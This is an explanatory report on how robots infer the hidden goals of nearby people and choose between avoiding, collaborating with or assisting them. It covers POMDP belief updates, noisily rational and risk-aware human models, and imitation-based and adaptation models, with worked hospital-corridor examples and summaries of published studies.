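# How a robot decides whether to avoid, collaborate with or assist a person it can only partly observe

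## The problem of acting near a person whose goal is hidden

Prediction is a basic problem in human-robot interaction, the branch of robotics that studies machines working among people. A robot that shares a space with a person must choose its movements partly by what the person will do next, which depends on a goal the robot's sensors can't measure. The robot's designers must also decide whether it should keep out of the person's way, share a task with them, or help them with something they want. Researchers have mostly studied these cases separately, in work on crowd navigation, joint tasks and assistive robots, but the same mathematics of acting under uncertainty applies to all three.

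A delivery robot might be taking blood samples along a hospital corridor to the laboratory when a nurse comes round a corner and walks towards it. An empty bed stands against one wall, and there is a supply room door opposite. The nurse may only want to get past, or may have come to move the bed, a two-handed job that is also on the robot's task list. The nurse may instead need a dressing pack, which the robot could fetch. For the first few steps, the nurse's walk looks the same in all three cases.

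Hospitals already use robots for part of this work. The robots make deliveries between clinical departments and laboratories, pharmacies and stores, as *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) describes, though staff may still have to load them, confirm receipt and step in when a delivery fails. Some are a moving base with a cabinet or a cart. Others have an arm and can do some of the handling. The robot in the corridor would need an arm to take anything off a shelf.

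### What the robot cannot see

Some things are hidden simply because they are out of sight. The robot can't see the nurse around the corner until late, and it can't see through the supply room door whether any dressing packs are left. *LEGS-POMDP* (2026), a system for robots that search for objects on request, treats the object's location as the hidden quantity and a person's ambiguous words and gestures as evidence about it. *CSIR* (2026) notes that current delivery tools expect recipients at fixed places, whereas clinicians move about. The robot therefore has to work out where someone is from partial sightings. The user study in *Look Further* (2026), run ahead of a planned delivery service in Toyota's Woven City, covered a head-on meeting in a corridor and a meeting at a blind corner.

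A better-placed camera would show the robot what is round the corner but not the nurse's goal, which the robot has to infer from behaviour. That behaviour is often ambiguous early on, when knowing the goal would be most useful. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* that different goals often share their first actions: assembling a chair begins much like assembling a stool, and making pancake batter much like making muffin batter. A robot that only watches may learn almost nothing about the goal until the actions differ.

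The robot may also be unable to tell whether the nurse has noticed it. A nurse reading a chart while walking will not make room for the robot, whatever the nurse's goal. The closest formal treatment is the repeated game in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which concerns a slightly different piece of knowledge. In that game, the person can learn what a robot action is worth only after the robot has taken it, and the robot cannot observe whether the person has learned. The robot treats this as unknown until the person later gives the best response available. It could treat whether the nurse has noticed it in the same way. A shift to one side is good evidence that the nurse saw the robot, but walking straight on is much weaker evidence of the opposite, because the nurse may have seen the robot and expect it to give way.

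Finally, the nurse cannot see the robot's goal, which matters to the robot because the nurse will act on a guess about it. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) sets up a construction task in which the human and the robot each have a private target, so each has to work out the other's. The robot's movements do not always reveal what kind of robot it is, either. In a simulation in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023), a person works with a robot that may be capable or confused. Under the best policy, both types took the same actions, and a rational partner ended with the same belief about each.

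### The decision problem

The standard model for one agent acting over time without seeing everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant, including what the robot cannot see. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives the formal definition, which applies to the corridor as follows.

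| Part of the model | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| States | All the ways the situation could be | Positions of robot, nurse and bed; the nurse's goal; whether the nurse has noticed the robot |
| Actions | What the robot can do at each step | Drive on, slow down, stop, move to the wall, take one end of the bed, fetch a pack |
| Transition model | Probability of each next state, given the state and the action | Where the nurse will be in a second, given the goal and the robot's move |
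| Observation model | Probability of each sensor reading in each state | The camera shows the nurse's position and heading, and nothing behind the corner |
| Reward | A number for each state and action | Credit for delivered samples, a moved bed or a fetched pack, depending on the stance |
| Discount factor | The weight of later reward against immediate reward | How much a delay now counts against a delay at the laboratory |
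| Initial belief | Probabilities before any evidence | How often people in this corridor are only passing through |

A solution is a policy: a rule that assigns an action to every belief so as to make the expected total of discounted reward as large as possible. The belief is the robot's probability distribution over everything it cannot see. After the robot takes action $a$ and receives observation $o'$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

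$$b'(s') \propto P(o' \mid s', a)\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts which states $s'$ might follow from each possible present state $s$. The factor in front corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the rest. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.

In a made-up example, the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the nurse is passing through, 0.2 that they have come for the bed and 0.2 that they need a supply. The nurse takes two steps down the middle of the corridor, which is equally likely under all three goals, so the probabilities don't change. Then the nurse slows down between the bed and the supply room door. Someone passing through would do this with probability 0.1, someone who has come for the bed with probability 0.6, and someone who needs a supply with probability 0.3. Multiplying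 these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.06, and dividing by their sum gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The bed is now the most likely goal, but a robot that seized the bed at this point would be wrong half the time.

Because the policy acts on beliefs, it can assign value to actions that only gather information. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook puzzle in which an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure (worth 10) and the other a tiger (worth −100). The agent can listen before choosing, which subtracts 1 from its total each time and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. Opening a door immediately has an expected value of −45. After one listen, opening the door that seems safer is still worth −6.5 on average, because the penalty for finding the tiger is much larger than the reward for finding the treasure. After two listens that agree, it is worth about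 +6.7. In the corridor, a short pause serves the same purpose as listening. It delays the samples a little but gives the nurse time to do something that reveals more about where they are going.

Studies of robots that move among people often simplify the problem by making positions visible and hiding only intentions. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (Gupta, Aladum and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that must cross a crowd to reach a moving recipient, such as a doctor walking between patient rooms. Each bystander has one hidden goal from a finite list of places. The robot starts by treating these goals as equally likely, then raises the probability of those that best explain how the person has just moved. Gupta and colleagues assume noise-free positions to separate uncertainty about intent from errors in locating people, although a real corridor has both.

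### The human model

The numbers 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 had to come from somewhere. They came from a human model, the robot's rule for predicting a person's next action from the situation and the person's hidden goal or type. If $g$ is the goal and $a_H$ the action the robot has just seen in state $s$, the update for the goal alone is

$$b'(g) \propto P(a_H \mid s, g)\, b(g)$$

and the human model is the term $P(a_H \mid s, g)$. Without it, the robot can record that the nurse slowed down but has no way to count this as evidence for anything. The same rule does a second job in the transition model, where it forecasts what the nurse will do after each move the robot might make. An error in the human model therefore damages the robot's reading of the past and its plan for the future together.

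People reach the same goal in different ways, and a usable model has to allow for that. A nurse who has come for the bed, for example, may go to the head or the foot first. Ghose and colleagues give each goal a set of possible policies, such as different orders of ingredients for one omelette, and average over the set to find how likely an action is. Their method assumes that the robot has the full list of candidate goals and that the person does not switch goals midway. Both assumptions are easier to guarantee in a kitchen experiment than on a ward.

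A robot cannot simply plan the best joint movement for itself and a person, because it does not control the person. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) points out that the human is not another actuator, so the robot can only estimate how the person decides and choose the policy that does best on average over what the person might do. Much engineering work uses a cruder approach. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025), a review of physical contact between people and humanoid robots, finds that controllers often treat the human as a disturbance or as an oversimplified controller. This can keep a robot upright when someone pushes it, but it does not help the robot work out why they pushed.

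A POMDP has a single decision-maker and represents the nurse's choices as probabilities in the transition model, whereas in a game the nurse has their own choices and reward.

### Three stances, defined by reward

The robot's belief represents what may be going on, and how the robot should act on that belief depends on its reward. A stance is the robot's relation to the person, defined by whose goal the robot pursues and how the person's goal enters the robot's reward. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) uses $r_R$ for the robot's reward and $r_H$ for the human's. Both rewards depend on what both parties do, and a parameter $\theta$ stands for the part of the human's reward that the robot may not know.

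An **avoiding** robot has a task of its own and pays a cost for interference:

$$r_R = r_{\text{task}} - c$$

Gupta and colleagues' planner rewards the robot for reaching its recipient, subtracts a little for every time step, and penalizes the robot for moving while closer to a bystander than a set safety distance. There is no such penalty when the robot is standing still. This is a sensible way to assign blame for collisions, but it measures interference poorly in a narrow space, since a robot parked across the supply room door can be in the way without touching anyone. Whether it is in the way depends on what the nurse came for, so even a robot designed only to avoid people can use a belief about their goals.

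A **collaborating** robot shares a task with the person, so that $r_R = r_H$, and both know it. Dragan calls this the perfect collaboration model. If the nurse and the robot both have the job of moving the bed, each gains when the bed arrives, and neither has to guess what the job is. Each may still have to guess how the other intends to do it, for example who will steer.

An **assisting** robot takes the person's reward as its own without knowing what it is: $r_R = r_H(\theta)$, where only the person knows $\theta$. Dragan argues for building robots this way because people are bad at writing down what they want, so a robot that treats its written objective as final will sometimes pursue the wrong thing. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) credits Javdani and colleagues with a POMDP method that treats the person's goal as the hidden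 state and could assist even with low confidence about that goal.

Collaborating and assisting can look the same once the robot is sure that the nurse wants the bed moved. But if the nurse changes their mind, an assisting robot no longer has a reason to move the bed, while a collaborating robot still has an unfinished task and a reason to carry on or call someone else.

No standard theory combines these three stances. The avoiding reward comes from crowd navigation, and the other two come from Dragan's account of interaction as a game. Terminology also varies a good deal between authors. Dragan uses "collaborative" for robots that should pursue whatever the person wants, which this report calls assisting. Bütepage and Kragic (2017), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, use "collaboration" only for partners who keep adapting to each other, as when one cook chops onions for the other's dish as well.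 They call it "cooperation" when the cooks split the meal into separate jobs. By the reward test, both pairs of cooks are collaborating because they share a goal, but they differ in how closely they have to coordinate.

### Competing, and merely working side by side

Competition and co-activity are easy to confuse with the stances. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012) classifies physical interactions by the cost that each agent minimises, which is made up of error (distance from a target) and effort. In collaboration, each agent's cost also includes the partner's error and effort. Competition differs mainly in that each agent counts the other's error and effort as gains. In what the paper calls co-activity, each agent's cost includes only its own error and effort, and whether the agents help or hinder each other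 depends on the task.

Co-activity can look hostile. Jarrassé and colleagues discuss an arm-wrestling robot that minimised only its own error, without accounting for what the human was doing. They also simulated two agents pulling one object towards different targets. The forces rose, and the movement took over 20% longer than when the simulated agents worked together, although neither agent stood to gain from the other's failure. An avoiding robot differs from a co-active one only in the term $c$. Without $c$, the robot still steers round the nurse if a collision would delay the samples, but it gives no weight to making the nurse wait.

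### Why one action does not reveal a stance

Suppose the robot in the corridor moves to the wall and stops. An avoiding robot might do this to let the nurse through. A collaborating robot might do it to leave room for the bed to swing out. An assisting robot might do it because it does not yet know what the nurse wants, and clearing the floor is useful for all three goals. Even a co-active robot might do it if waiting at the wall is the fastest way to get its own samples past. A reward, together with a belief and a human model, determines which actions are best, but an action does not determine the reward behind it, because different rewards can favour the same action in the same state.

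The three stances lead to different behaviour when the situation changes. If the nurse stops at the bed, the avoiding robot drives on as soon as the gap is wide enough, while the collaborating robot takes the free end. The assisting robot may also offer to take it, or may wait for better evidence that the nurse has not come for a dressing pack. To tell the stances apart, an observer would need to see several such moments and allow for the chance that the robot had misread the nurse.

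Field evidence needs the same caution. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers walked alongside delivery robots in crowded streets and found that people consistently had to give way and that the robots rarely moved first to avoid them. This is consistent with co-activity, but also with a cost for interference that was set too low, or with robots that relied on pedestrians to step aside because pedestrians usually did. The designers can tell which by reading the reward function, but the pedestrians, like the nurse, can judge only from a robot's movements.

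## The person as a rational agent

The corridor robot's interpretation of the nurse's behavior depended on three invented probabilities. A working robot needs a rule that produces such numbers for any goal and any action, including in rooms it has never entered. One way to get that rule is to assume that people have goals, meaning that they prefer some outcomes to others and mostly act to bring about the ones they prefer.

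Economists make this idea precise with expected utility theory. Each outcome has a number, its utility, and a rational person chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review for engineers, Ho and Griffiths (2021) find the theory attractive mainly because it carries over well to new situations. If the robot knows that the nurse wants the bed, it can predict that the nurse will walk round a trolley in the way, even if it has never seen anyone do so.

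Under the same assumption, a person's actions are evidence about their goal, because the goal makes some actions more likely than others. People seem to infer one another's goals this way. Ho and Griffiths cite experiments in which adults, children and even infants considered how much effort an action took when working out what someone wanted. However, these experiments studied how observers reason, and the people being observed may be less rational than the observers assume.

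### From values to probabilities

Nobody picks the best action every time. A model of a perfectly rational person would give every mistake a probability of zero, and a single zero would rule out the true goal for good, whatever the person did next. Robotics researchers therefore commonly assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones:

$$P(a_H \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s, a_H, g))}{\sum_{a} \exp(\beta\, Q(s, a, g))}$$

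Here $Q(s, a_H, g)$ is the value of action $a_H$, which is the total reward the person can expect after taking it in state $s$ if their goal is $g$. The sum runs over every action available to them. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how consistently the person chooses high-value actions. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of the best action approaches one. Many papers call this model "Boltzmann-rational".

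Suppose the nurse is now at a supply shelf and wants either dressings (goal A) or gloves (goal B). Reaching left has a value of −2 under goal A and −4 under goal B, while reaching right has a value of −4 under goal A and −2 under goal B. The values are negative because they measure effort. With $\beta = 1$, the exponentials are $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$, so someone who wants dressings reaches left with probability 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.018), or 0.88. Someone who wants gloves reaches left with probability 0.12. If the robot initially considers both goals equally likely, seeing one reach to the left raises its probability for goal A from 0.5 to 0.88.

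| $\beta$ | Chance of reaching left under A | Chance of reaching left under B | Belief in A after one left reach | Belief in A after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.998 | over 0.999 |

With $\beta = 0.2$, the robot would need to see five separate reaches to the left to become as sure as it is after one with $\beta = 1$. How much the robot learns from a reach also depends on the nurse's alternatives. If a cart blocks the right side of the shelf, the nurse will reach left whatever they want, so the robot learns nothing from that reach.

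Unlike a reach, which is a single choice, a walk down a corridor is a long series of choices. Dragan applies the same exponential rule to whole paths, so a path becomes more likely as its total reward rises.

### Estimating how consistent a person is

The choice of $\beta$ makes a large difference, yet researchers have often set it by habit. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work usually left $\beta$ out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of evidence. They tested estimating it from data instead. Their robot had to learn what a person wanted on a grid of coloured squares, and the person could demonstrate a route, say which of two routes was better, or stop the robot partway along one. Some of these tasks are harder than others, so a person may be more consistent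 in one than in another.

Ghosal and colleagues added a calibration phase. They gave the person a known goal, recorded their choices, and looked for the $\beta$ that made those choices most probable. Knowing the goal helps because the formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and the values. A nurse who cares twice as much about the dressings but is half as consistent behaves exactly like the original nurse. The robot can't tell the two apart unless it already has some information about the scale of the values.

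With simulated people who chose very noisily, the fitted $\beta$ led to much better learning than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true value. Overestimating $\beta$ also did more harm than underestimating it. At the supply shelf, for example, a nurse with $\beta = 0.2$ who wants gloves will still reach left 40% of the time. After seeing that reach, a robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ will put a probability of 0.88 on dressings, when the evidence supports only 0.60. A robot that underestimates $\beta$ is slower to draw a conclusion, but still favors the goal that the evidence supports. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under their true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. They recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate.

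Underestimating $\beta$ can still reduce how much the robot learns when it chooses which questions to ask. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparing routes ($\beta = 10$) and very poor at demonstrating them ($\beta = 0.1$). A robot that assumed $\beta = 1$ for both misjudged which kind of feedback would be more informative, so it learned less.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who had to give demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The practical difficulty is calibration, since a hospital can't easily ask a busy nurse to pursue a practice goal while a robot observes. Ghosal and colleagues left open how best to estimate $\beta$ without this calibration.

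### The short-sighted person

A single coefficient describes how often people miss the best action, but it doesn't capture any particular pattern in their mistakes. One common pattern is to choose whatever is best right now and deal with the consequences later. Dragan describes a model of such a myopic person, who responds to the robot's action $a_R$ with

$$a_H^*(a_R) = \arg\max_{a_H} r(s, a_R, a_H)$$

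The person and the robot share the immediate reward function $r$ and differ only in how far ahead they look. The person considers just the present step, while the robot adds up the reward over the whole task and picks the action that leads to the highest total, given the person's short-sighted response to it.

Dragan and her collaborators studied this with handovers. Participants took an object from a robot and placed it at a goal location. The reward was the person's comfort, which the researchers expressed as an ergonomic cost for each way of holding the object. A person who takes a mug in the most comfortable way may then have to twist their arm or change their grip to put it on a shelf.

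Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking the mug by the handle causes 1 unit of discomfort now and 6 at the shelf, while taking it by the body causes 2 now and 1 at the shelf. Someone who plans ahead takes the body, for a total of 3, but a short-sighted person takes the handle, for a total of 7. If the robot holds the mug by the handle, only the body is free, so the short-sighted person also ends up with 3. This makes the handover slightly less comfortable but the whole task much easier.

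Dragan reports that this kind of planning guided people to do better at the task. The person still chooses how to take the mug, but the robot has narrowed the choice without asking, and it has to be right about where the mug is going. If the person only wanted a drink, the robot has made the handover awkward for no benefit. In *Intent-Handover*, another handover system, a vision-language model (a neural network that handles images and text together) combines the person's spoken request with a camera view to identify which part of the object they will use. The robot then keeps that part free. In a study with 30 people, this increased their trust in the robot.

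### People facing risk

In the noisily rational model, a better action is at least as likely as a worse one for any $\beta$ of zero or more. The model can therefore predict an even split between two options, but never that most people will choose the worse one. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, looked for cases in which most people do choose the worse option, and found them where outcomes were uncertain.

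Their alternative uses cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It replaces each reward $R$ with a perceived value:

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{b} & \text{if } R < 0 \end{cases}$$

When the exponents $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, a difference between two large amounts feels smaller than the same difference between two small ones. When $\lambda$ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains. Another function replaces the true probabilities with perceived ones, usually overstating small probabilities and understating large ones. The robot averages the perceived values, weighted by the perceived probabilities, and puts the result into the same exponential formula as before.

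In the driving study, 30 people recruited online imagined returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. Running a red light would cost them $500, but stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. Kwon and colleagues set the chance of the light turning red at either 5% or 95%. They also varied how much people knew about that chance, and whether they had eight seconds to decide or as long as they liked. Most people stopped in both cases, although stopping was the better choice only at 95%. Both models matched the choices about equally well at 95%, but only the risk-aware model came close at 5%. When one option was far better than the other, people took it in 93% of trials, so they were not choosing carelessly.

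The second task was building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Fifty people watched videos of both and said which they would build. A later workshop version of *When Humans Aren't Optimal* reports that 84% chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model can predict at most 50%, because the stable tower is worth less on average.

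Ten people then built towers with the real arm. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that assumed noisy rationality and one with a robot that used the risk-aware model. People chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot that assumed noisy rationality predicted the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to replan. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled less far, although the reduction in arm travel was only borderline significant. Participants also rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient. They preferred working with it too, but this result was weaker and not statistically significant.

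These results support the risk-aware model less strongly than its fit to the data suggests. The "optimal" tower was better by only one point on average, so anyone who disliked watching a tower collapse had a good reason to build the other one. The risk-aware model also has six adjustable parameters, compared with one for the noisily rational model, and in the online cup study Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. Matching one percentage is easy with six parameters. Taking the square root of each reward, leaving the probabilities alone and setting $\beta$ to 0.7 already gives about 84%, and many other settings would do the same.

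A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is a better test of prediction. Seventeen people played two maze games, each with a 95% chance of one version of the maze and a 5% chance of another with different rewards. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's choices in one game and tested them on the other. The risk-aware model did better overall. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 people gave up a guaranteed reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. But 15 of the 17 also accepted a lower average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. No single level of random noise explains both results.

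### When errors follow a pattern

The maze results fit decades of findings in psychology. Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption of rationality is false, citing work since the 1970s in which Kahneman, Tversky and others documented systematic departures from it. If errors follow a pattern, a robot that treats them as random will keep misreading people in the same way, however long it watches them.

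Fitting $\beta$ can partly compensate for systematic biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several biases that the robot's model left out. Fitting $\beta$ helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because their best-fitting $\beta$ varied from one goal to another, so a value calibrated on one goal did not transfer well to the next. In an extreme case of short-sightedness, however, the formula reproduced the person's behaviour about equally well under every candidate goal, so the robot could not infer what the person wanted.

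Modelling each bias directly, as Kwon and colleagues did for risk, is more precise. But there are many known biases, and Ho and Griffiths point out that it is hard to know which one will dominate in a new setting, so this approach loses the main advantage of a rational model. They prefer resource rationality, the theory that people make good use of limited time and attention. On this view, thinking is a series of actions that take time and effort, and a sensible person stops when further thought is no longer worth it. For example, someone with time to imagine only a few outcomes may do well to concentrate on the extreme ones, which biases their estimates but makes them less erratic.

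Resource rationality can in principle make predictions about new situations, as the older theory could, but someone still has to specify which mental steps a person can take and how much time or effort each one takes. Ho and Griffiths wrote in 2021 that engineers had no ready-made model of human behaviour to use. They also reported that a neural network with no built-in theory, trained on people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological model.

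### Where the values come from

Every version of the formula needs a value for each action under each goal. To compute these values, the robot has to solve the person's planning problem once for every goal on its list, in addition to its own planning problem. Designers usually simplify the task. The myopic model looks only one step ahead, and Kwon and colleagues' driving and cup studies involved a single decision. A fuller model would assume that the person solves the whole game between human and robot. Dragan rejects this approach, partly because the computation is intractable and partly because people don't make everyday decisions that way.

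The other half of the problem is knowing what the person cares about, which faster computers would not solve. Kwon and colleagues' robot needed to know the points for each tower and the odds of a collapse. The handover robot relied on an ergonomic cost function that its designers had specified because it seemed reasonable. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues say that this function, from their own earlier work, might be wrong even for an average person. People whose movement is limited by age, injury or disability may differ a good deal from the average.

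Bestick and colleagues had the robot learn the person's cost function. The robot assumes that each person has a most comfortable arm posture and that discomfort grows with the squared distance from it, with some joints mattering more than others. At each handover, it offers an object in a certain way, sees which of the possible grasps the person chooses, and uses the noisily rational formula to update its belief about their preferences. The researchers compared a robot that always made the offer it currently believed was most comfortable with one that made the most informative offer. In simulations with a two-joint arm, the robot that made informative offers learned faster, while the other never properly learned which joints mattered most. However, some of the informative handovers were less comfortable.

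A robot can learn values that nobody can write down, but only by assuming that the person's choices reflect them. If someone takes a mug awkwardly because their other hand is full, the robot would draw a false conclusion about their arm.

### Goals that change

A nurse on the way to fetch dressings may hear an alarm and turn back. The simplest goal inference, including the method of Ghose and colleagues, assumes that the person's goal never changes. Suppose the robot at the supply shelf has seen five reaches to the left with $\beta = 1$, and the nurse then decides to get gloves, which are on the right. Each reach to the right cancels one to the left, so the robot must see five of them before it is undecided again.

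The belief update for a POMDP can remedy this, because its transition model can include changes in the person's goal. If the robot allows a 5% chance of a switch before each new reach, its probability that the nurse wants dressings is still about 0.99 after the five reaches to the left. The first reach to the right lowers it to 0.69, and the second to 0.22. The robot notices the change after two reaches instead of six, but a couple of clumsy movements are also more likely to mislead it when the nurse still wants dressings.

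Some behaviour is harder to explain by a goal. A nurse may sanitize their hands at every door out of habit, or follow a rule that one task must come before another. Ho and Griffiths describe models that add habits and social norms to the usual rewards, and others that use formal logic to express goals with a required order. These models describe people more accurately, but they give the robot many more explanations to consider for each movement, and it may not have time to consider them when someone is walking towards it.

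## The person as an imitative agent

A robot can also learn to predict what people will do directly from recordings of them, without explaining why they do it. If most nurses in the recordings sanitized their hands at the supply room door, the robot predicts that the next nurse will too, whatever they came for. Here the robot's predictor imitates the person. "Imitative" can also describe the person, because someone who works with a robot may adopt the robot's way of doing a task. The robot can model this copying to estimate whether its own actions can change what the nurse does.

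### Reproducing recorded actions

The simplest way to train such a predictor is behaviour cloning. Researchers record people at work and store each moment as a pair: the situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the person took in it. A neural network takes in a situation and gives a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimizing

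$$L(\phi) = -\sum_i \log P_\phi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Unlike the noisily rational formula, $P_\phi(a_i \mid s_i)$ contains no goal. Many motion predictors work similarly, taking a person's recent positions as input and outputting their likely next positions.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a neural network to imitate people playing a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions into pots and serve the soup. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. For each of five kitchen layouts, the researchers recorded about 16 games between two people, or roughly 36,000 steps by individual players. That is little data for a neural network, so they used a small one and gave it 64 hand-picked features as input, such as the relative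 position of the nearest onion.

A cloned model reproduces people's habits and systematic errors without modeling their causes. If Kwon and colleagues had cloned the behavior of the people in their cup-stacking study, the clone would have predicted the stable tower about as often as people chose it. It would also have been quick to run, because the robot would not have had to solve the person's planning problem for every possible goal. But if the researchers had then changed the points for each tower, the clone would have had no basis for predicting whether people would choose differently.

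Even in familiar kitchens, the cloned cooks sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. Small errors can also build up, because one wrong prediction may put the simulated person in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where the next prediction is more likely to be wrong. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) cites a result that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. For example, if a predictor has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and all its predictions after that are wrong, it gets about 2 out of 20 wrong on average, compared with 0.2 if its mistakes had no lasting effect.

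Planning makes this problem worse. The robot searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, which may be one that no robot or person took in the recordings. The plan then relies on the predictor where it is least reliable. One remedy is to record people with the current version of the robot, retrain the predictor and repeat, but those people have to put up with the robot while its predictions are still poor.

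A robot can do much to avoid the nurse using a forecast of where the nurse will be, but to assist the nurse it needs the nurse's reward, which a cloned predictor does not contain.

### A person who takes up the robot's plan

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues consider a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, or turn it the other way. The first option is more likely to succeed because the robot can detect the exit only when facing the door, but the person doesn't know this.

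In the bounded-memory adaptation model, a mode is a way of doing the task that specifies what both partners do. The person follows one mode and uses the last $k$ steps to judge which mode the robot is following. If the two modes differ, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability $\alpha$, their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their current mode. The model is imitative because the person doesn't compare how good the two modes are.

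If each disagreement gives the person a fresh chance to switch, the probability that they have switched after $n$ disagreements is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

After two disagreements, the probability that the person has switched is 0.75 if $\alpha = 0.5$, but only 0.19 if $\alpha = 0.1$. A person with $\alpha = 0.1$ is more likely than not to have switched only after seven disagreements. By then, it would usually have been quicker for the robot to do the task the person's way.

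The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, so it keeps a belief about it. Nikolaidis and colleagues allow five values from 0 to 1, which the robot initially treats as equally likely, so their average is 0.5. When the person sticks to their own mode after a disagreement, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Ignoring a small allowance for random actions, this lowers the average to 0.25, and if the person sticks to their mode again, it falls to 0.17. If the person had switched the first time, the average would have risen to 0.75. The robot plans with this belief in a POMDP where only $\alpha$ is hidden. It starts by turning the table the better way, continues if the person seems adaptable, and otherwise switches to the person's mode.

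The same approach works when the person controls the robot. In an example from *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles, but the robot rates the other bottle higher. The arm first moves straight ahead, which commits it to neither bottle, and the robot checks whether the person changes their input to match.

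For the table-carrying study, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited people online to turn a simulated table by clicking buttons. The instructions made the worse direction look closer, and the researchers kept only people who preferred that direction. After other exclusions, 69 participants remained. If the person and the robot chose different directions, the table didn't move. One group worked with a robot that always insisted on the better direction, so participants had to switch to finish. A second group worked with a robot that used the adaptation model. A third group swapped roles with their robot during training so that the robot could learn their preference.

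When the robot used the adaptation model, 57% of people switched to the better direction, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference. People also rated this robot more trustworthy than the one that always insisted, which one participant called "stubborn". Satisfaction did not differ significantly.

In a pilot with 30 people and a memory length of $k = 1$, the partners kept swapping modes in 23% of cases, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When a person returned to their original mode, which the robot had just adopted, the robot mistook this for adaptation. The main study used $k = 3$. But a longer memory makes the robot slower to notice a change in the person and greatly increases the number of states it has to plan for.

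The difference in switching is partly a result of the design, because people have little reason to switch when the robot has learned to do what they want. The study is better evidence that a robot can work out which people to pressure than that people copy robots. Several people who switched explained the robot's behaviour, for example by saying there wasn't enough room to turn the other way. They may have taken its persistence as information about the task, and so been reasoning about the robot rather than simply imitating it.

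### A person who learns what the robot can do

The later study of partial adaptation, *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, focuses on this kind of learning. A person and a robot clear a table, and their score is the number of objects that end up in the bins. The robot can't lift the farther bottle while it is full of water. It also doesn't know where one of the bins is, so it may knock that bin off the table when reaching for a bottle beside it. The person doesn't know about either limitation at the start.

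| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

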